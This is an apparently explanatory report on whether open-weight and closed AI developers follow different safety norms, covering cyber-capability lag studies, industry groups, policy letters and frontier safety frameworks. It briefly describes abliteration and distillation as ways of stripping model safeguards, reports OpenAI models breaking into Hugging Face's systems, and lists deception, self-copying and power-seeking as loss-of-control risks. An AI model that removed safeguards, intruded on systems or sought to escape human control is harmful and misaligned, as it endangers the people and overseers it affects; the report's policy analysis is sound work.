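# Whether developers of open-weight and closed AI models follow different safety norms

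## What open and closed release mean, and what would count as a difference in norms

Some AI developers publish their trained models as files that anyone can download. These are open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Other developers keep the files private and let people use their models only through an app or an API (a programming interface through which one program sends requests to another). These are closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT line. The two groups have different safety norms if they differ in the practices their members promise, expect of one another or regularly follow to limit harm from their models. This question is separate from the old dispute over which way of releasing models is safer.

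### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A language model produces text by a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers used in this arithmetic, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Training, the expensive part of making a model, sets the weights by adjusting them to improve the model's predictions over an enormous body of text.

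Inference means running the finished model on a new question, which leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning is a further, much smaller round of training on new data, which changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour. Anyone who has the weights can do both. Customers of a closed service can run inference, but they can fine-tune the model only if the developer sells that option.

Developers can publish a model's weights without publishing its training data or code. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, reserves the term "open source" for models released with all three, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2. He places Nvidia's Nemotron models in between, since Nvidia releases much of the data but not all. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition in *The State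 of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. Without the data and code, outsiders cannot rebuild a model or check what went into it. They can still run and alter it using the weights, which is why Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, treat the weights as the most important component for governance.

### The ladder of access

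"Open" and "closed" each cover several levels of access to a model. The research organisation Epoch AI labels the models in its database as unreleased, available by API, downloadable with restrictions on use, or downloadable without them. Adding vetted access near the closed end and full open source at the open end gives six levels.

| Rung | Who can run the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer alone | Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, as of May 2026 |
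| Vetted access | Users the developer has approved, on its service | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview |
| Hosted service | Any customer who accepts the terms | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| Downloadable weights, restricted licence | Anyone with the hardware, though the licence limits some uses | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Downloadable weights, unrestricted licence | Anyone with the hardware | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b |
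| Fully open source | Anyone with the hardware, who can also study or repeat the training | Ai2's OLMo |

Vetted access is the least familiar of these. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave it first to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which is Anthropic's own account, reports that the defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

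The largest step is from the third rung to the fourth, where the model no longer has to run on machines the developer controls and can run anywhere. A restrictive licence does little to restore the developer's control. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military projects used Meta's open-weight models although Meta's licence forbade it.

A company can also release different models in different ways. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each have both API-only and downloadable models in Epoch AI's table. Meta, for years the best-known American publisher of weights, appears there with Muse Spark, which it offered through an API. Access to a single model can also change over time. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. It is therefore safest to compare releases rather than companies. "Open-weight developer" is shorthand for a company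 whose leading models are downloadable, and it describes some companies poorly.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

One difference central to comparing open and closed release is that nobody can recall published weights. People copy the file, share it and keep it on private machines. The developer can release a corrected version, but the old one stays in circulation for as long as anyone wants it.

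The second is that the developer no longer controls how the model is run. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), that control lets a developer detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, decide who gets access, and withdraw the model. An open-weight developer may well run its own hosted service with filters and account checks, but users can go elsewhere. Epoch AI's table includes Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 as served by the hosting companies Fireworks and Together, respectively, and AISI did not use the developers' own services when it tested open-weight models.

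Many users see these losses as advantages. AISI lists the following among the benefits of open weights: no provider can change or retire a model that people rely on, no data goes back to the developer, and researchers can do safety work that requires the weights, including some of AISI's own.

An open-weight developer has to get more right before launch than a closed developer, who can correct some mistakes afterward. If developers' practices depended only on risk, we would expect more testing before an open release than before a closed release of an equally capable model.

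### How far open-weight models trail

The usual reply is that the two models are seldom equally capable. Releasing an open model adds little to what people can already do if closed models with the same skills have been on sale for months. This added risk is called marginal risk, and its size depends partly on how long open models lag behind closed ones.

AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyberattack skills in two ways. In one, it gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a piece of cryptography. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from those a technically minded novice could do to those that take an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. AISI then matched each open model to an earlier closed model with a similar success rate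 and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed like Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, from four months earlier, at all four levels. DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed like Opus 4.5, from five months earlier.

The other measurement used "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier.

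The headline estimate is therefore a lag of four to seven months. AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also puts the model level with Opus 4.6 on cyber skills, but only level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability.

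The headline describes the best open-weight model on each test. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier, so V4-Pro's lag there was longer. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because there are few ranges and none has active defenders. AISI tested only cybersecurity, and it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are.

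Any such figure is also hard to use as a forecast. A lag of four months means that an open-weight model has caught up with a closed model from four months ago, not that it will catch today's leader in four months. In April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI said its result could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. The next open-weight leader, Kimi K3, did not. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, against 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its choosing, which the strongest models did in 20 cases on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against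 Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap more to reliability over long operations than to basic knowledge of security.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, consider it strong at building complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview is, but two models can share this ability without scoring equally. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at Epoch AI, places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. That puts it level with the leading closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

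Measures of general ability give a similar range. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on another index on December 3, 2026 and found that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out 29 days earlier, so the figure depends on the date of measurement. It also depends on the test. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. All of these comparisons use publicly available closed models, and developers may have had stronger ones in-house.

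A lag of some months only partly supports the marginal-risk argument. The earlier closed model ran behind its developer's safeguards, but the open-weight model that matches it can run without them, so it may give an attacker something new even though it is no more capable. Price matters too. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised rates. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare by fixing the weaknesses they find.

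### Promised, done and disclosed

"Norm" can refer to what a developer promises, what it tells the public it has done, or what it does. Promises appear in company policies, signed commitments and industry group documents, while disclosures appear in the papers that accompany a model. Practice is the hardest to observe because most of it happens inside the company.

Meta's record in 2025 shows why promises, disclosures and conduct need to be considered separately. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta had a written safety framework, released its most advanced open-weight models to date, and published no assessment of them against that framework. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one, so outsiders cannot tell from the policy or the lack of a report whether Meta carried out the assessment. A comparison that treated silence as inaction or a written policy as conduct would be unfair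 to companies that test carefully but publish little, and too generous to those that publish a lot but test little.

Outside testers can sometimes observe a developer's practice directly. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits, which is evidence about the model Moonshot released, regardless of what Moonshot wrote. Downloadable weights make such checks easier because testers don't need the developer's permission. However, testers can't learn from these checks which tests the developer ran before release.

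### When a difference is systematic

A difference between the two groups counts as systematic here if it appears across several developers and several practices, and if it persists when country, law, company size and model capability are similar. The first condition rules out differences caused by a single careless or unusually thorough laboratory.

The second condition is hard to meet because openness overlaps heavily with the other factors. AISI's July comparison matched two open-weight models, both Chinese, with closed models that were all American. Four of the five open-weight developers that Lambert gives as examples are Chinese. Country and capability are also correlated. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, nearly twice the lag of the leading Chinese one. If open-weight developers as a group publish fewer safety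 tests, the cause could be their openness, Chinese law and custom, smaller staffs, or the belief that a trailing model needs less testing.

Comparing models from a company that releases both open and closed ones partly solves this problem, because country, law and size stay fixed. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025 and launched the closed GPT-5 two days later. The two still differ in capability, scoring about 141 and 150 on Epoch AI's index, a gap slightly larger than the average between the open and closed frontiers in early 2026. Alibaba provides a closer match. The July 2025 version of its open-weight Qwen3-235B scores about 146, and Qwen3-Max, released only through an API that September, scores about 145, a difference well within the margin of error. If Alibaba treated those two models differently, the manner of release would be a leading explanation. But one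 company cannot establish a pattern, and the first condition would still be unmet.

A difference that meets both conditions can still arise either because a practice is impossible with open weights or because a developer chose not to adopt it. A developer cannot suspend the account of someone who runs the model on a private machine, so the absence of account suspensions among open-weight releases is poor evidence of lax norms. But any developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before release and publish the results, so one that does not has chosen not to. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI makes roughly this distinction. As Özcan and colleagues describe it, core safety measures before release apply to open and closed models alike, while open-weight developers, who can hardly monitor use afterwards, should concentrate on safeguards before release,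 documentation and warnings to those who build on the model.

Even when open release makes a safety practice impossible, its absence can reflect the developer's norms, because the developer chose how to release the model. A company that publishes weights knows which controls it will lose, and could have kept the model on a hosted service until it had replacements. When a practice can't be applied to open weights, the relevant evidence is whether the developer weighed that loss before release, and whether it substituted another protection or held the model back.

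## What the industry groups ask of their members

Companies can adopt shared safety norms by joining a group that sets conditions for its members. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members build some of the most capable models, sets safety conditions for joining but lists no penalty for members that stop meeting them. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which promotes open models and tools for cybersecurity, states no safety conditions for joining. An older group, the AI Alliance, promotes open AI more generally.

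### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's executive director listed the same six members in testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists the conditions for joining. An applicant must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also show that it supports safety research, including outside evaluations, and that its own safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must take part in the Forum's activities and help fund them for at least three years.

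None of these conditions concerns how a company releases its models, and Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models when it joined. The capability condition is also looser than the word "frontier" suggests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. The best open-weight models trail the closed frontier by less than twelve months, so some of them probably qualify. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek could therefore meet the capability condition, though they would still need the published guidelines and the review process.

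The Frontier Model Forum can reject an applicant, but it is in a weak position to discipline a member. Representatives of the member firms sit on its operating board and the firms' fees pay for its work, so any penalty would have to come from the member's competitors, who also fund the Forum. The founders also promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds in their launch announcement, but the Forum's mission page mentions only the operating board.

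The Forum requires little of its members after they join. They must publish their guidelines and have a review process, but they do not have to publish the results. Meta therefore broke no membership rule by publishing no assessment of its 2025 open-weight models, and it was still a member in June 2026.

Much of the Forum's work is on dangerous capabilities and how to measure them. By late 2024 it had set up workstreams on biological threats, cyberattacks, model security, evaluations and safety frameworks. It had also helped establish a research fund of more than $10 million with several philanthropies. In early 2025 it published briefs on how to report biological safety tests and on the thresholds in safety frameworks, which are the levels of capability or risk at which a developer must act.

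The members also have an agreement to exchange sensitive information, which they signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what it covers:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards);
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

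The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used what they learned to improve their safeguards. They had also used the exchange to develop guidance on answering biology and cybersecurity questions when the answers could be used for good or harm. The agreement is voluntary and the exchange is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much each company contributes. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

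Sharing information about new jailbreaks helps closed developers more than open-weight ones, because a closed developer can block a jailbreak for every user at once, while an open-weight developer cannot update the copies people have already downloaded.

### The AI Alliance and the Open Secure AI Alliance

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023. It describes itself as a community of technology creators, developers and adopters who want to advance safe and responsible AI through open innovation. It has a code of conduct and guidelines on competition law, and people can apply to join its working groups. Its projects include Tapestry, an open-source platform for building AI collaboratively, and GEO-Bench-2, a benchmark for AI that works with geographical data. It has published advice on testing business applications and commented on a draft report about frontier models in California.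 Most of this work helps people build AI systems and check that they work as intended, whereas the Forum's evaluations mainly test for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm.

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists 37 partners at the launch, including Nvidia and the foundation itself, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The alliance had 120 partners by early August, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*. The Linux Foundation took over the alliance's governance from Nvidia on September 2, according to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026).

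The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites companies, researchers and governments to join if they want to help build defences. It suggests that they contribute tools, models or research, work on shared standards, and help shape guidance for policymakers. It does not mention any safety record that applicants must have. Such a requirement would make little sense for many of the partners, such as the bank Capital One and the food delivery company DoorDash, which have no frontier models to assess. But the same terms apply to Nvidia, Mistral and other partners that publish model weights.

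Most of the partners' contributions protect the software around a model. An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model tools, passes it information and carries out its actions. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes the main contributions. Nvidia offers NOOA, a framework meant to make agents easier to test and audit. Hewlett Packard Enterprise works on a system for verifying the identity of agents and services, and Microsoft has a harness in which several agents look for exploitable bugs together. Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing open models, offers Safetensors, a file format for weights that cannot run hidden code when loaded. Safetensors protects people who download a model from malicious files, but it doesn't limit what they do with the model.

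### How far the contrast holds

The Forum mostly studies when a model is dangerous and what its developer should do about it, while the Open Secure AI Alliance mostly helps people use existing AI to defend their software and agents. The division is not strict, since Meserole's testimony also recommends AI for cyberdefence and mentions the same Microsoft tool that Nvidia lists. Several members of the Open Secure AI Alliance have also drafted their own information-sharing scheme, SAFE, for learning from security incidents in confidence. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says that SAFE would cover both open and proprietary systems and would avoid blame and enforcement.

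Developers that keep their model weights private can also support open standards and share tools openly. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block have contributed projects for connecting and instructing AI agents to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. PYMNTS's *Linux Foundation Says New Organization Brings Open Governance to Agentic AI* lists Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the foundation's other leading members.

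The groups differ more clearly in who carries the responsibility. The Forum's conditions apply to the developer before release, while the Open Secure AI Alliance concentrates on the permissions, monitoring and recovery that a business sets up around a model after choosing it. In its launch text, Nvidia calls for strong safeguards and rigorous evaluation but does not specify which tests a developer should run or what result should stop a release. The Alliance gives its members the least guidance on the period before release, when an open-weight developer has the most control over its model.

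### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

The open groups have been more specific about what they want from governments. Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* (2026) reports that the White House was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models in July 2026. On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Two days later, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership".

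The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. Google and OpenAI then added their names over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, but Anthropic did not. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August 3, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which includes the full text. OpenAI's signature does not necessarily mean it had changed its mind, since the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

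All the letter's requests are to policymakers. The signatories want more computing power for startups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no premature restrictions on open models. They also ask policymakers not to confuse distillation (training one model on another's outputs) with theft. They promise nothing about how they will test or release their own models. The letter is therefore good evidence that they agree about regulation, but poor evidence that they share a safety norm.

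Anthropic replied within days in a statement, "Our position on open-weights models". It denied ever calling for a ban on open-weight models and described those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. It also argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do little for safety, because the people likely to misuse them are seldom legitimate American businesses. Instead, it asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

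Neither side wants a ban and both favour testing, but they disagree about what should justify a restriction. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Anthropic wants the decision to rest on tests run before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for a product that its maker can withdraw, but riskier for published weights.

Anthropic's proposal may hold back more open models than closed ones, although it applies the same test to both. A closed developer could argue that the filters and account checks on its service will keep a dangerous ability from doing much damage, but an open-weight developer could not. The difference would come from the risk rather than from bias in the rule, but it would also help companies that sell closed models, including Anthropic.

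Axios suggests that how a company makes money helps predict its position. Nvidia benefits from every new model that needs chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they can supply. Commercial interest is a reason to check both sides' claims carefully, but it does not determine whether they are true.

### Openness as a safety practice

Supporters of open models argue that openness is itself a way to make AI safer. In November 2024, researchers and engineers met in San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. The proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), argue that outsiders can independently examine an open model and develop protections that suit their own communities. The contributors' employers included Mozilla, Hugging Face, Meta, Mistral and Google DeepMind, so the idea has also had support inside a leading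 closed developer.

The Linux Foundation bases its version on the history of open-source software. Almost all commercial programs contain open-source components, which the foundation attributes to anyone being able to inspect the code, find flaws and fix them. It expects open models to benefit in the same way. It adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. The foundation also signed the July letter, which makes the same case, in places in nearly the same words, so the two documents should count as one argument.

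When OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, closed services refused to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This shows that defenders may need a model that no provider can switch off or restrict, but not that everyone must have the weights. Meserole cites programmes in which Anthropic and OpenAI give approved defenders access to advanced cyber abilities, which could meet much of the same need. But defenders have to get approval before an emergency and then depend on the provider during it.

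The comparison with open-source software does not hold for misuse. People who run an open-source web server want its flaws repaired because those flaws expose them to attack, but a criminal who uses an open-weight model to write malware has no reason to switch to a corrected version that refuses. Scrutiny can reveal that a model's safeguards are easy to remove, but this does not make existing copies safer. Scrutiny helps more when the flaw harms the model's own users, such as a hidden backdoor or a tendency to write insecure code, because those users will want the corrected version.

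Anthropic raises a related objection, doubting that wide access to powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Its main example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Defenders are better placed in cybersecurity, because they can find a flaw with the same model the attacker uses and repair it in days. Nearly all the evidence that the open groups offer comes from cybersecurity. It supports their case there but has little bearing on biological risk.

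The Forum's director, Meserole, raised a narrower concern with Congress, that distillation transfers a model's abilities to the copy but not its safeguards. If the copy's developer then publishes the weights, anyone can misuse those abilities without safeguards to hinder them. Meserole did not recommend restricting open weights, and the Forum has a policy against lobbying.

The Linux Foundation accepts part of the objection, acknowledging that modified versions of a model are hard to trace and that openness does not guarantee trust without testing, safeguards and human oversight. On that view, openness supplements other safety practices but cannot replace them.

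### The Paris Call

In November 2026, developers of both open-weight and closed models signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which deals with open weights directly. It came out of a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on November 9. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. It omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adds the Japanese company Sakana AI.

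Both lists of signatories include open-weight developers. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its language models, and Black Forest Labs publishes those of some of its image generators. OpenAI and Microsoft have also released open-weight models, though neither is mainly an open-weight developer. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

Developers who signed agreed to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also agreed to build ways of shutting down model operations "within their control", a phrase that excludes downloaded copies.

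The wording on modified models is weaker still. Developers "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove safeguards, including by abliteration, which alters a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. They also acknowledge the importance of addressing this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. No developer promises to make safeguards harder to remove, or to hold back a model whose safeguards are easy to remove. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks force, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Even so, Anthropic and Mistral have now both signed the same description of the problem, whereas they did not both sign the July letter.

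### Who belongs to what

The table shows where the main companies stand. For the Open Secure AI Alliance, it uses Nvidia's longer list of partners, which includes Amazon, Mistral and Cohere. Those three are not on the Linux Foundation's launch list. The Paris column follows the Dutch government's list.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Open Secure AI Alliance | July 2026 letter | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
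| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face, Mistral, Cohere | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | No | No | No | No |

The Open Secure AI Alliance calls its partners a coalition, and the term also fits the signatories of the July letter, who made a joint request to Washington. But it is misleading if taken to mean two camps with rival safety norms, because their memberships overlap. Five of the Forum's six members signed the letter, and two of them also joined the Open Secure AI Alliance. Meta helped found the AI Alliance and belongs to the Forum, but it is not in the Open Secure AI Alliance. Axios' explanation from business interests fits Nvidia and Anthropic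 well, but Google and OpenAI less well, because they sell mostly closed models and still signed.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, in the last row of the table, develop many of the most capable open-weight models. They belong to neither the Forum nor the Open Secure AI Alliance, and they signed neither the letter nor the Paris Call. What these groups ask of their members is therefore evidence mainly about American and European companies, and shows almost nothing about the norms of the leading open-weight developers.

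## What developers have promised in their own risk policies

Many developers also make their own safety promises in written policies called frontier safety frameworks. These state which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google designed theirs mainly for models that stay on their own servers. In late 2026, DeepSeek and Z.ai, two of the Chinese open-weight developers missing from the industry groups, put their names to documents written for models that anyone can download.

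### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first risk policies in 2023. The practice spread after May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, says the commitments encourage companies to identify red lines for worrying capabilities and to plan what they would do if a model crossed one.

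Sixteen companies signed at first. They agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Meta, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) signed alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the commitments covered both open-weight and closed developers from the start. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign, but DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 Chinese companies that made separate safety commitments in December 2024 on matters such as testing, data security and transparency.

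The Seoul commitments are voluntary and let each company set its own thresholds, so two signatories could keep the same promise with very different policies.

### How a framework works

In a framework, the developer chooses risk domains, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and sets a capability threshold for each. The threshold describes what a model would have to be able to do before ordinary precautions stop being enough. The developer also states which extra safeguards a model needs once it reaches the threshold, and who decides whether those safeguards are good enough for release. The format has become standard enough for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to write a template for a hypothetical developer. The template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), draws mainly on the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice.

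One threshold in the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to someone with only a basic technical education. A model that reached it needed safeguards that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the threshold, so it launched the model with those safeguards.

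Some Level 3 measures, such as filters that check conversations in real time, limit what users can get from the model. The others protect the weights from theft. Both kinds work only if Anthropic runs the model itself, since publishing the weights would remove the filters and make protection against theft pointless. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version relies more on regular public risk reports and no longer commits Anthropic to hold back a model unilaterally whenever its safeguards fall short.

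OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. It sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse include monitoring, action against accounts and restricted access, all of which depend on its servers.

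OpenAI also applied this framework to its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. It trained a copy on harmful tasks, concluded that even this copy did not reach "High", and published the weights. The release therefore did not depend on safeguards, and OpenAI could have enforced few of its usual ones after publishing the weights. In practice, an open-weight model can most easily satisfy this kind of framework by staying below its capability thresholds.

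The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, including harmful manipulation, and for models that might undermine human control. It combines deployment limits with security for model weights, partly because people who obtain the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models, but the framework's main protections are for models whose weights Google keeps private.

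A Chinese framework makes the same assumption of control as American companies do. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0 with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. For models of intermediate risk, it relies on checking users' identities, filtering API inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy the model. Its companion, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, points out that a developer loses all three safeguards when it publishes the weights.

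### Meta and other publishers of weights

Meta wrote its first framework, the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, while its best models were still downloadable. It judged models by the harm they could enable through cyberattacks and through chemical and biological weapons. Meta would stop developing a model that posed "critical" risk and keep one of "high" risk inside the company, but could release one of "moderate" risk. The same scale applied however Meta meant to release the model, with no stricter test for publishing weights. Even so, the rule for "high" risk suits open release better than a rule that relies on filters, because Meta withholds the model.

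Meta, which has published model weights for years, later released its Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2. Tse and colleagues cite this policy when they write that developers themselves acknowledge that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are still underdeveloped.

Nvidia joined the Seoul commitments after the summit. In 2025 it published its own policy, which grades models by their capabilities, intended use and autonomy. METR's comparison of frontier safety policies that year covered twelve companies, including Nvidia and Meta but not Mistral, Alibaba or Moonshot.

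Mistral's absence is hard to interpret because a company could have a complete policy that the public never sees. Mistral signed the European code of practice, whose safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to write a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish a summary only in some circumstances.

Less evidence is available on Alibaba and Moonshot. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's policy has been described as the first in China to deal specifically with open-weight release. If that is right, neither Alibaba nor Moonshot had published such a policy before December 2026. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced that they would reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, to make publishing the weights safer. This promise covers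 only cyberattacks and lacks the thresholds and decision procedure of a framework.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On the evening of December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. In it, the company said for the first time when it would withhold a model's weights. By the next day the summary was gone from DeepSeek's website. Guancha noticed the removal and based its report on copies that users had saved. It is unclear whether DeepSeek withdrew the policy or only took down the summary. The outlets that described the text agree on its main points.

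DeepSeek assesses the risks of hosting a model separately from the risks of publishing its weights, because people who download the weights do not get the filters that run on its servers (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). ChinaTechNews adds that hosting and publishing each need their own approval. DeepSeek could therefore offer a model on its website and refuse to publish the weights.

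The policy covers four domains. Two, cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, also appear in the American frameworks. The third is harmful manipulation, which means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few people whose decisions have large effects. The fourth is loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, lists self-copying, self-improvement, deception and seeking power among the behaviours in this fourth domain.

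In each domain, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the protections available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Liu writes, for example, that a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so poses a different risk from one that also has the tendency. The distinction is more useful for a hosted model than for a downloadable one, because someone with the weights can train the tendency into the model.

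DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the world's leading models behind controlled interfaces. Based on this comparison, it assigns the model one of three tiers in each domain separately, because a model with ordinary overall scores could still lead in one dangerous area.

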